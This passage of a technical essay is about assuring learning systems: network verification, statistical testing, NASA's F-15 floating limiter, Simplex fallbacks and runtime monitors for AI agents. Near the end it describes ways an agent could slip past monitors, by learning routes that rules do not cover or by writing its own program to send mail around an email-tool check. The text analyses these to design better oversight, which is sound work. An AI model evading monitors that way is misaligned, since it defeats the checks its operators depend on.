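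The parameter counts overstate what verification can handle, however, because what the proof must cover matters as much as the size of the network. One set of problems used image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, but some of the properties to be proved covered only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs that covered every state of a control system within set bounds used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are especially hard to verify. The team that supplied the vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers, and the reduced models labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

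One set of problems did involve language. A language model turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorted the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The tools had to prove that the classifier would put every list of numbers within certain regions in the right class. The proof did not cover the language model, so the guarantee would not apply if the model turned an unusual phrasing into numbers outside those regions.

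Language models also have a vast number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs. To prove a property for every text up to a given length, it may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²³ texts of just five tokens. The paper concludes that verification needs a set of inputs with enough structure to analyse as a whole, such as all texts that fit a given pattern. An engineer might be able to define such a set for a form with fixed fields, but people do not write to chatbots in fixed patterns.

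More hardware helps up to a point. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the results, and they completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier. But they found that when the verifier splits a problem into cases, it uses most of the memory for extra values it stores for each neuron, not for the weights.

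Even with unlimited hardware, engineers could not verify a requirement that no one has specified. Researchers study robustness partly because a short formula can define it. A proof that a classifier gives the same label to slightly altered pictures is useful to someone worried about tampering, but it provides no evidence that a chatbot is honest.

### Carrying a proof over to new weights

Each of these proofs applies to only one set of weights. *MUC-G4* (2025) notes that verification research typically treats the network as fixed, and proposes reusing parts of an old proof after engineers compress a network by rounding its weights or removing some connections. Reusing proofs would matter for a system that updates often, since it would otherwise need a complete new proof after every update.

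So far, reusing proofs has produced modest savings. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method based on templates. A template is a set of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network behaves correctly. If a new problem produces only values inside the template, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network, a template after the second layer that catches half of the problems saves about 36% of the work (half of five-sevenths), minus the time spent making and searching the templates. In tests on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, the share of problems the templates caught varied widely, and in some cases templates were very unlikely to save any time. The paper's own tool, which decides where to place templates and whether to use them, was on average 1.13 times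 as fast as an earlier template method. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from remembering which cases an earlier run had ruled out, but only for related questions about the same network. Neither method makes an old proof valid for new weights, so if training changes the layers after a template, someone has to prove the template again.

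In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate, before any update, a region of weights within which the network keeps its performance on an earlier task. They then restrict training to that region.

For example, a classifier with a single weight, w, might accept an input x if w × x is at least 1. If its task is to accept 0.8 and reject 0.3, any w from 1.25 to 3.3 works. If training on new data proposes w = 4, the method moves it back to 3.3, the nearest value in that range, regardless of what the data were or how the training worked. If a second task requires the classifier to accept 0.5, w must stay between 2 and 3.3, and each further task may narrow the range again.

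For a real network, the region can be a box that sets a range of values for each weight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large region, because one that contained only the current weights would be safe but would leave no room for learning. In tests on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages, their method matched or beat standard ways of preventing forgetting, which come with no guarantee.

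The box describes all the permitted updates at once, so engineers don't have to list them. One calculation covers the whole box, which also reduces the need to predict each update. An otherwise unbounded change of weights becomes more like tuning parameters within known ranges. But the requirement must still be a number that engineers can calculate from examples, such as the error rate on the earlier task. Because they have only a sample of examples, the guarantee for new inputs from the same source is probabilistic. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which extends the method to agents that learn by trial and error, notes that interval arithmetic becomes looser with each layer, so deeper networks get smaller certified regions. Tighter methods exist but need more computation.

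### A learner that chooses among known options

Engineers can also let the learner's weights keep changing and restrict what it can choose. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) describes self-adaptive systems in which a learning model that keeps updating during operation helps the managing system make decisions. The rest of the software stays the same.

The lifelong learning loop is a further layer on top of the managing system. One component stores what the system observed, how the learner was set up and what action followed. Another searches for data that differ significantly from anything in the store and labels them as a new learning task. A third collects the relevant records and, if necessary, gets a human operator to label some of them. The last retrains or replaces the learning model. The loop runs less often than the managing system, for example once every 20 adaptation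 cycles.

Gheibi and Weyns tested this design against three kinds of drift, meaning changes in data that make a trained model less accurate. In the first, the inputs change suddenly, as when machinery on a building site starts to interfere with radio links. In the second, the inputs change gradually, as when sensors age. In the third, outcomes appear that fit none of the model's existing categories.

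For sudden drift, they used a simulation of DeltaIoT, a sensor network at KU Leuven with 15 motes. The system could choose among 216 options, which differed in how some motes divided their messages between two routes. In each cycle, the learner predicted the packet loss and energy use of every option, and the system chose the one with the best predicted combination. The simulation ran for 1,500 cycles, representing ten days, with intermittent periods of heavy interference. During drift, a perfect chooser would have had a median packet loss of 8.84%. The median loss was 19.56% with an ordinary learner that updated itself with each new observation. With the lifelong loop, it was about 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points above the perfect chooser's, depending on the type of learner.

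Retraining from scratch on all past data worked about as well but took longer each time. Gheibi and Weyns estimated that after 6,500 cycles, it would no longer finish before the next decision was due.

The test of gradual drift used three years of recorded data from 16 gas sensors. A classifier had to identify the type of gas in a tank so that the system could send it to the right users. A classifier that never updated was right 35% of the time, one that learned from recent data 77%, and one with the lifelong loop 88%. With the lifelong loop, about one identification in eight was still wrong, and each error could send gas to the wrong users even though the system could choose only among known valve settings. Limiting a system to known options prevents harm only if something also checks whether the chosen option suits the situation.

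The third experiment, described in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024), included such a check. This version of DeltaIoT had 16 motes and 1,296 options. Before the system chose an option, a statistical model checker estimated the option's packet loss and energy use from explicit models and the latest measurements of interference and message load. The learner sorted these estimates into groups, which people had ranked from best to worst. The system went through the options in random order until it found one in the best available group.

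After 250 cycles, interference changed the network so much that most options no longer fitted any group. The system could treat a few misfits as outliers, but once there were more than ten, it put each option in the old group it most likely matched. Packet loss rose to 38.0%, compared with 17.7% for an ideal classifier and 18.0% for the full lifelong method. Every ten cycles, the lifelong method checked whether more than 20% of the estimates lay outside the known groups. If so, it proposed new groups and showed them to an operator, who could redraw them and rank them against the old ones.

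Without the operator, the lifelong loop made no difference, and packet loss stayed at 38.0%. The loop could detect new groups but could not determine whether people would prefer them. The model checker had been estimating packet loss throughout, but the system had no rule for ranking outcomes that nobody had considered. So the operator was supplying a missing requirement, and Gheibi and Weyns call this feedback "essential". They tested six orders in which the groups could appear, and operator feedback clearly improved the system's overall performance in three of them. In the other three, the old classifier already did well.

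These simulations covered one small network, so they are weak evidence of how often such drift occurs elsewhere. They do show why limiting the learner to a fixed set of options preserves much of the guarantee. Retraining could not add to the 1,296 options, so the list stayed complete, and the learner could not alter the models that the checker used. If the learner made a mistake, the network would run in a worse configuration than necessary, but still one that engineers had defined and could simulate beforehand. Composer's training is not limited to a fixed set of options.

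The part of the guarantee that survives still depends on the checker's models, and a better learner would not correct an error in them.

### Testing without a model

For systems with neither bounded options nor a certified region of weights, engineers can fall back on statistical testing. This treats the system as a closed box and needs only a supply of realistic inputs and a way to judge the outputs. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that it passes n independent, randomly chosen tests is:

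(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each test, the probability of it passing 3,000 in a row would be just under 5%. So if a system passes them all, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation is the same whether a network has 275 parameters or a trillion. To support a claim of one failure in a million with the same confidence, the system would have to pass about three million tests in a row.

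This method removes the need to predict behaviour from the weights. It also makes informal requirements easier to handle, because a person may recognise a misleading answer without a formula for it. But the reviewers have to be reliable. If they miss half of the misleading answers, 3,000 apparent passes support only the claim that at most 1 in 500 answers is misleading. Kaulen and colleagues report that one tool in the verification competition also includes a closed-box statistical method, conformal prediction, which copes better with large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

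The quantity p applies only to one version of the system and one distribution of inputs. Imagine an assistant that gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions about medicines and never fails on anything else. If 1% of its users' questions are about medicines, it fails once in 5,000 questions. It has a better than even chance of passing 3,000 tests, and the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 questions would be true. Then a pharmacy chain adopts it, and half of the questions are about medicines. The assistant now fails once in 100 questions. It has not changed, and the earlier calculation was correct for the earlier users. People who search for questions that cause failures would make the estimate even less reliable, because their questions are not a random sample from the distribution the engineers tested.

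Changing the weights has a similar effect. After an update, p is the failure rate of a different function, which the earlier tests did not sample. Engineers have no basis for assuming that a small update changes p only slightly, because they lack a model that predicts the effect of a weight change. Notes that an agent saves for later sessions cause the same problem.

A developer can respond by testing every version. Composer gets a new version about every five hours, so 3,000 tests per version would mean one test every six seconds. Software could easily run and judge tests at that rate, but human reviewers would find it hard to keep up. Three million tests per version would mean about 167 per second.

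### Why testing alone is not enough for critical systems

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that testing can never be enough where failures must be extremely rare. For example, regulators expect that no aircraft of a given type will suffer a catastrophic failure of a critical system over the fleet's whole life, which works out at about one failure in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

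Aircraft nevertheless meet this standard because engineers also know how the system works and have examined its design for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work makes engineers 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours of successful testing can support a prediction of about 10n failure-free hours. Engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. For the few aircraft that fly in the first year, they may need to predict only 100,000 failure-free hours, which requires 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for the second year.

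Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning cannot supply that initial confidence, because training develops a network's behaviour by experiment and nobody understands the result well enough to show that it has no faults. They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can fully assure.

Their companion paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), divides traditional assurance into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the final assurance case. Learned behaviour makes it hard to specify how the system works and to verify that it works that way. General-purpose models also make the earlier steps hard, because their developers do not know where customers will use them and so cannot list the hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers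 failed to verify its software against the requirements. The failures came from requirements that did not deal with every hazard, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not properly address the failure of a single sensor. If that record is a guide, engineers with a perfect verifier for neural networks would still have to do the most error-prone part of the work, which is writing requirements that address every hazard.

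The best reply to Bloomfield and Rushby rests on two points they concede. The first is that guards often need AI. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect those vehicles, which in practice takes a trained network. Engineers therefore need evidence about some learned components, whatever architecture they choose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and describe a spectrum between trusting the AI and trusting only its guards. The second point is that partial understanding is useful. In their calculation, 95% confidence cuts the necessary testing tenfold. Proofs about small networks, certified regions of weights and restricted options may not explain a whole system, but each can justify some confidence before testing starts.

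Many uses of AI also require less testing. A tool that drafts emails does not need to be as reliable as a flight control system, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that direct testing might be feasible for a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, though they stress how hard it is to make the tests representative. Software is also easy to copy, and a million copies in continuous use would accumulate a billion hours of operation in six weeks. Those hours can provide strong evidence about failures that users can survive and report, but they do not help if the first failure would be a catastrophe.

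That part of the reply works much better for a frozen system than for one that keeps learning. If a version lasts five hours, a million copies of it would accumulate five million hours of use, which is 1/200 of what a claim about a billion hours needs. Even with the tenfold benefit of prior confidence, they would have only 1/20 of the hours needed. Evidence from earlier versions could fill the gap only if engineers had grounds to think that the new version behaves like the old ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the changes that such an argument has to address.

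## Limiting outputs and reverting to a trusted fallback

The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend can work without a model of the learner. A runtime monitor checks what the learner does. If the behaviour crosses a limit, the monitor switches control to a fallback, a simpler controller that engineers already trust. Some of the most detailed tests of this method come from aviation, where engineers have worked on learning controllers for decades.

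### Stored settings and learning in flight

Gain scheduling is one of two ways of making a flight controller adapt that Jacklin (2008) contrasts in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Engineers design an ordinary controller, then choose its gains for each combination of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration. The gains are the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. The flight computer looks up the right set as conditions change. Within each condition the controller stays the same, so engineers can check every stored set in simulation and in flight. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, notes that an aircraft often has as many as 30 sets and that each needs certification. Gain scheduling is step 1 on the scale of changes, switching among listed configurations.

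The other kind of controller learns its gains, or a correction to its commands, in flight. Engineers want such controllers mainly for damaged aircraft. A wing can lose any part of its surface and a rudder can jam at any angle, so no finite list of gains covers every case. But a controller that can change its commands enough to save a damaged aircraft can also make a healthy one unflyable. Rushby blames adaptive control for the 1967 crash of NASA's X-15 research aircraft, which killed its pilot.

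When Jacklin wrote, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any controller that learns in flight for US civil airspace. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) reported the same ten years later. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) did too, but the sources it cites for this date from 2005 and earlier. An approval since then is unlikely. The 2025 draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324*, an industry standard for machine learning in aviation from SAE International and EUROCAE, allowed only models that finish learning before deployment, and the European regulator's detailed AI specifications were still proposals in September 2026 (EASA, 2026).

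Research flights have gone further than the rules. Konatala and colleagues tested a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet, in 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023. The controller started with no model of the aircraft. It learned from sensor readings how the aircraft responded to its control surfaces, and used reinforcement learning to work out how to follow commands to pitch or roll. It met the design specifications in 4 of the first 8 trials and in 25 of the 28 that followed. In two of the early failures it learned the aircraft's response with the wrong sign, and in one of these its commands were also reversed. Both failures in December 2023 came when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. Konatala and colleagues did not test it in turbulence or with an engine failure.

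Jacklin sees only two ways to certify a learning controller that nobody can show to be reliable in every condition. Engineers can narrow what it is required to do or monitor it in flight. By then, NASA had been working on monitors for a learning controller in an F-15 fighter.

### The learning F-15

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes NASA's effort to keep an aircraft handling normally after a failure, such as a jammed stabilator (one of the movable horizontal surfaces at the tail). The test aircraft was sound, but the pilot could use a cockpit menu to have the flight computers imitate a failure, either by locking the left stabilator at a chosen angle or by changing how the canards, small wings near the nose, responded to commands.

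The controller had four parts. A reference model turned the pilot's stick and pedal movements into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would show. A second part used a model of the undamaged aircraft to calculate which movements of the control surfaces should produce that rotation. Ordinary feedback then corrected the remaining error. Finally, a neural network learned patterns in the error and added a correction of its own:

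U = WᵀB

dW/dt = −G (Z B + L |Z| W)

U is the network's correction, and B is its list of inputs, which combines sensor readings, control commands and constants. Each input has a weight in W. Z is a learning signal calculated from the difference between the desired and actual rotation, and G sets the speed of learning. The term Z B changes a weight most when both its input and the error are large. The term L |Z| W pulls every weight back towards zero. For example, if L is 0.1 and an input stays between −1 and 1, its weight can only shrink when it is above 10, because the second term then outweighs the first.

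The network learned by adjusting its weights within upper and lower limits set in configuration files. Its structure was fixed, and engineers had chosen its inputs for known physical reasons. This puts it at step 2, tuning parameters inside a fixed structure, so a method that worked for it may not work at step 3 or 4.

### What the stability proof leaves out

According to Larson and colleagues, a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded. Such a proof uses a quantity V, similar to stored energy, that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If V can never increase, the system stays within bounds. For example, suppose an error e shrinks at a rate of half its size per second, so de/dt = −0.5e. If V = e², then dV/dt = 2e × (−0.5e) = −e², which is never positive, so the error cannot grow.

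Jacklin points out that the proof doesn't guarantee the error will shrink quickly. If de/dt were −0.001e, V would still never increase, but the error would take more than 11 minutes to halve, far too long for a pilot with a jammed tail surface. The proof also needs a mathematical description of the aircraft. If damage changed the equation to de/dt = +0.1e, V would grow and the old proof would no longer apply. Nguyen adds that standard Lyapunov theory cannot measure how close a system is to instability, whereas engineers can calculate this margin for an ordinary controller.

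Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* shows how much a proof about this type of controller has to assume. Tiwari used software to search for a suitable V and check it. One result is that if the squared gap between the network's correction and the actual effect of the damage never exceeds 1 in the model's units, the squared tracking error always eventually returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage. But a network that keeps the gap this small has already learned to compensate for the damage, which is the thing in doubt. Tiwari also proved that the weights stay bounded, assuming that neither the damage nor the network's inputs change. Tiwari calls the assumption about the inputs strong, and many inputs, such as the roll rate, would change constantly in flight.

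None of these proofs covers a fault in the computer that runs the network. Even if a proof about the learning law is correct, a faulty processor could send a command that the law didn't produce. The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but NASA ran the network on a single processor to keep the design simple. The engineers worried most about a "hardover", an erroneous command that moves a control surface quickly and holds it there.

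### A threshold that tripped too late

NASA's first safeguard was an envelope monitor, which compared 16 quantities, including speed, altitude, roll rate and acceleration, with fixed limits. If any went out of range, it returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. The pilots had also required that switching the network off not change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight. Level flight is 1 g, so the vertical acceleration could reach about 3 g.

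The engineers then simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The envelope monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated hardover in roll, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below the monitor's limit. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem. The acceleration rose by 4.5 g after the monitor tripped, so with the same overshoot, limiting the peak to 3 g would have required a threshold of −1.5 g, and the monitor would have tripped in level flight. An earlier trip would probably have reduced the overshoot, because the aircraft would have had less time to start rotating. Even so, a level turn at a 60-degree bank produces 2 g, so a threshold low enough to stop a hardover in time could easily have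 prevented ordinary manoeuvres.

### The floating limiter

The engineers' solution, called a floating limiter, places a moving window around the network's command for each axis of rotation. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window re-centres on the command, but it can only move slowly. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter holds it there. A timer then starts, and if the command is still at the edge when the time runs out, the aircraft reverts to its conventional control laws.

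Suppose the window extends 50 units either side of its centre, the centre can drift by 1 unit a second, and the timer runs for a tenth of a second. (These round numbers are close to the initial settings for pitch.) A command that swings rapidly between +40 and −40 passes through unchanged. If a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 200, the limiter holds it at 50, so the control surfaces receive a quarter of the erroneous command for a tenth of a second before the network is switched off.

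In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. It did about as well when the engineers combined a hardover with an imitated failure:

| Simulated hardover | Peak without the floating limiter | Peak with it |
|---|---|---|
| In pitch | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| With a canard failure | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| With the left stabilator locked | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

In the canard case, the load on the forward fuselage reached more than twice the design limit without the floating limiter. With the limiter, the load stayed well below NASA's ceiling of 80 percent of the design limit.

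The floating limiter succeeded because it reduced the command before the command reached the surface, without waiting to establish whether there was a fault. Acceleration is a late sign of a bad command, since it builds up only after the surface has moved and the aircraft has begun to turn. A fixed cap of 50 units would also have stopped the hardover, but the moving window can allow the large, steady correction that a damaged aircraft may need, as long as the correction builds up gradually.

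The limiter also signalled the network to stop learning whenever it held a command at the edge of the allowed window. Larson and colleagues do not explain this choice, but the learning law suggests a reason. While the limiter holds back part of the command, the network would be learning from errors that changing its weights cannot fix. Suppose the aircraft needs a correction of 80 units and the limiter allows only 50. The error persists, so the law keeps increasing the weights, and the network's command may climb to 120 although the aircraft still receives 50. Once the window drifts far enough, the network overcorrects. Control engineers call a similar problem windup.

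Letting the window drift slowly gives the best protection against a hardover, but it also blocks the corrections that a damaged aircraft needs. The engineers therefore used three settings. In pitch, the window could drift by 1 unit a second when the network was first engaged, by 50 or 60 during the three seconds after a stabilator failure, and by 60 to 90 after that. Although the method needed no list of the network's possible behaviours, it still relied on a list of possible aircraft failures, because the drift rates depended on the type and size of the failure. The engineers could set these rates because they had chosen the failures themselves. With real damage, something would first have to identify the failure.

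Even with these settings, the limiter sometimes disengaged a network that was working properly, in some cases almost as soon as it was engaged. This happened mostly in pitch and with the most severe failures, where the network could have helped most. Severe failures call for large, fast corrections, which a monitor that measures only the movement of the command can fail to distinguish from a hardover. The false alarms occurred in simulations with pre-programmed stick movements, and the engineers overcame them by using recordings of real pilots, who had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. Pilots also had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift, since this might trip the limiter.

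The evidence for the floating limiter is thorough but comes from simulation. The engineers inserted a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They generally did not fly a test condition if any run exceeded the load ceiling. In a test flight with the left stabilator locked, the aircraft's motion closely matched the simulation, which gives some reason to trust the other simulation results.

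Researchers have also tried to monitor the quality of the learning. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a program for the F-15 network that calculates a range around each output, meant to contain the correct value with 95 percent probability. In simulation, the range widened briefly even when the aircraft was healthy and the network was making small adjustments. It became much wider when a control surface jammed, and widest in a case close to the limit of stability. The width is a useful warning, but using it to trigger the fallback would create the same problem as the floating limiter, because the network's outputs are least certain just after damage, when the aircraft most needs them.

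### The Simplex pattern and shielding

The F-15's safeguards resemble a general design called Simplex, which Rushby credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. An untrusted controller operates inside an envelope that a certified controller protects. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, which Rushby compares to a guardrail, and the certified controller takes over when the system reaches that limit.

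A vehicle driving towards a wall shows where the guardrail has to be. The learner chooses the speed, and the fallback is a simple brake. If the vehicle travels at speed v, the brake takes t seconds to engage, and it then slows the vehicle by b metres per second every second, the stopping distance is:

d = v t + v² / (2b)

At 10 metres a second, with half a second's delay and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop. At 20 metres a second it needs 10 + 40 = 50. A monitor that always brakes 15 metres from the wall works at the lower speed and fails at the higher one, just as a fixed acceleration limit failed for the F-15. A better monitor would keep recalculating the distance as the speed changes. The formula doesn't depend on how the learner chose its speed, so the learner could be a network with a trillion weights that change every night.

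But the formula does depend on the brakes and the road. If rain halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop at the lower speed, and a monitor still set for a dry road will brake too late. Simplex therefore still needs a model of the fallback and its surroundings, even though it doesn't need one of the learner.

For that reason, Rushby recommends Simplex for some uses of adaptive control but not for others. It could work well when adaptive control is used to reduce the number of stored gain sets or to find the most efficient trim (the resting position of the control surfaces). Crude classical controllers would keep the aircraft within its safe envelope, and they would be cheaper to certify because they would only have to be safe, not perform well. But a classical controller's envelope is worked out for an intact aircraft, so after serious damage the fallback may be unable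 to fly the aircraft at all. The fallback would then have to be switched off, leaving the learning controller in control. Rushby thinks nobody could certify an automatic switch for this and pilots would never use a manual one.

NASA could rely on its fallback because its engineers had chosen the failures and simulated the return to conventional control with those failures in place. That was reasonable for research flights, but it does not show that the fallback would save an aircraft with unplanned damage.

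A related method, shielding, checks each action before it takes effect. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield uses a model of the agent's surroundings to work out which actions would let the agent stay safe afterwards, and it blocks or replaces the others. In the vehicle example, the shield would let the learner accelerate only if the vehicle could still stop in time. The learner keeps control but has fewer actions to choose from. The shield's guarantee also holds however the learner's weights change, provided the model of the surroundings is right and every action passes through the shield.

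### Three conditions for a working fallback

The F-15 and the vehicle suggest what a monitor with a fallback needs:

1. The danger shows in a quantity that the monitor can measure.
2. The fallback is safe from every state that the monitor permits.
3. There is enough time to recover after the monitor trips.

The roll hardover violated the first condition because the sideways acceleration never reached the envelope monitor's limit. Serious damage can violate the second. The pitch hardover violated the third because 10.5 g was already unavoidable when the monitor tripped at 6 g.

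The conditions also depend on one another. A monitor that trips earlier leaves more time and puts fewer demands on the fallback, but it causes more false alarms. People can also disrupt this balance. Nguyen reports that NASA's F-15 programme encountered pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections make the aircraft's swings worse. A controller that adapts while the pilot adapts to it is hard to test without the pilot.

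### Language-model agents and the measure of danger

A shop's customer service agent might read orders, issue refunds, send emails and save notes for its future sessions. Some dangers are easy to measure. A monitor can add up refunds, count emails, check whether an address is outside the company, and recognise a command that deletes files. These checks do not require a model of how the language model behaves, and they remain valid when the developer changes its weights.

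Other harms depend on what an action means. An email promising a ten-year warranty that the shop does not offer can have the same length, recipient and format as an accurate one. Whether it does harm depends on the shop's policy and on what the customer then does. The shop could use a second language model to check the emails, which might catch many errors, but that monitor would also be a learned component and would need its own evidence that it works reliably.

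Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. The agent might read a confidential price list and later use it to answer a competitor's question. A rule that checks each action separately would allow both. To catch this, the monitor would have to record what the agent has read and recognise the same information in a later message, even if it is reworded.

The floating limiter's counterpart for agents is a limit on the rate of action. Suppose a fault makes the agent issue a $50 refund every second. In an hour it would give away $180,000, but a limit of $500 an hour would stop it after ten refunds. As in the F-15, this works because the harm builds up and the limiter can cut it off early. It works much less well when a single action does all the damage. A tenth of a second of bad commands barely moves an aircraft, but in that time an agent can send an email that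 discloses a customer's medical history.

A limit that moves with the agent's recent behaviour can also miss gradual drift. For example, the agent's notes might lead it to raise its average refund by 2 percent a week. A monitor that checks only for sudden changes would allow every increase, although the average would nearly triple in a year. The F-15's limiter had a fixed maximum and minimum as well as the moving window, and an agent that learns needs fixed limits for the same reason.

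### Time to recover, and something to fall back on

Unlike aircraft, software agents do work that can mostly wait. A monitor can hold an email for ten minutes, or until a person approves it, and the shop loses little. The check has to come before the email is sent, as in shielding, because nobody can unsend it once it has arrived. Engineers can also make some actions reversible, for example by having the agent move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or prepare payments that become final only at the end of the day. These measures create the recovery time that the third condition requires, but only for harms that someone notices within that time.

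Waiting for human approval also has a drawback, because false alarms use up people's attention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them is unsafe. A monitor that wrongly stops 1 percent of safe actions will raise about ten false alarms a day. A reviewer who has approved the last fifty requests may well approve the next without reading it, so an unsafe action can get through even if the monitor measures the right quantity in time.

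The hardest condition for agents to meet may be having a safe fallback. The F-15 had fallback control laws that could fly the aircraft, but most agents have no simpler controller that can do their job, so the usual fallback is to stop. Stopping is safe for an agent drafting a reply, but stopping halfway through moving a customer database to a new server could leave the records split between the two servers. Stopping is a safe fallback only if engineers have divided the work into steps that can each be left unfinished or reversed.

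The other common fallback is to restore an older version. This can remove a bad update to the weights or delete a misleading note, but it does not undo what the newer version did, such as sending emails or paying refunds. The older version may also fail if its surroundings have changed. If the newer version reorganised the order records, the older one may misread them, just as a controller for an intact aircraft may fail on a damaged one. Engineers would therefore have to test the older version again in its current surroundings. Restoring an older version also helps only if that version lacks the fault. Cursor's coding model learned over many updates to avoid risky edits by asking questions, so the version from five hours earlier would have had nearly the same habit.

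### An evaluation of runtime rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tests a language for writing runtime rules for agents. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. For example, when an agent is about to run a command, a rule might check whether the command would delete files outside the project folder and, if so, require the user's approval. The rules run outside the language model, so enforcing them does not depend on the model following instructions.

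The rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code. They stopped every hazardous action in tests with agents that control household robots and made self-driving vehicles comply with traffic laws in every test scenario. The checks took milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which would save people much of the work of writing them by hand. Its rules identified 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the robots, about 96 percent of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards.

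These are good results for a method that needs no access to the model's weights, and they fit the first condition. A program can check speed, distance and the state of a stove, but the effects of a piece of code can be much harder to recognise before it runs. The results are weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, because a benchmark contains only hazards that somebody has already thought of.

A monitor that stops nine in ten unsafe actions is valuable, but its contribution to a safety claim is easy to overstate. If an agent attempts an unsafe action once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses one in ten, an unsafe action gets through once in 10,000 tasks, provided the monitor catches the agent's future errors as reliably as it caught the errors in the test. Learning can undermine that assumption. If training rewards the agent for finishing tasks and a rule blocks one way of finishing them,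 the agent may learn another way that the rule does not cover. The rule then catches a smaller share of the unsafe actions, even though it still works as written.

Self-modification can have the same effect more directly. Suppose a rule checks every use of the shop's email tool, and the agent writes itself a small program that connects to the mail server. Messages sent by that program never trigger the rule. The engineers could move the check to the network connection, which all outgoing mail has to pass through. The check would then cover programs the agent has not yet written, as long as the agent cannot change the connection too. But at that level the monitor may see only encrypted data and an address, so it could block messages by recipient but not by content.

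## Whether old evidence survives an update

A check on an agent's outgoing mail stays useful when the agent changes. Most other evidence describes one version of a system, so every update puts it in doubt. But engineers of ordinary software seldom start over after a change, and instead work out which claims it could affect and recheck only those.

### Rechecking only what a change affects

To do this, engineers divide the system into components and write down, at each interface, what one component relies on another to do. They can then use assume-guarantee reasoning, whose basic rule is:

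if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨G⟩

The first condition means that component M₁ guarantees A whatever M₂ does. The second means that M₂ guarantees G as long as A holds. If both are true, the two components running together (M₁ ‖ M₂) guarantee G.

In the message example, M₁ could be the sensor's link to the relay and M₂ the relay's link to the gateway. Let A be "at least 95 percent of messages reach the relay". If the second link works 96 percent of the time, at least 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2 percent of messages reach the gateway, which meets the 90 percent requirement. Suppose engineers then replace the sensor's radio. If the new one delivers 97 percent of messages to the relay, A still holds and they don't have to recheck the relay's link. If it delivers 94 percent, A fails and they have to redo the calculation for the second link. The network would still meet the requirement,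 at 90.2 percent, but the old evidence doesn't show this because it assumed A.

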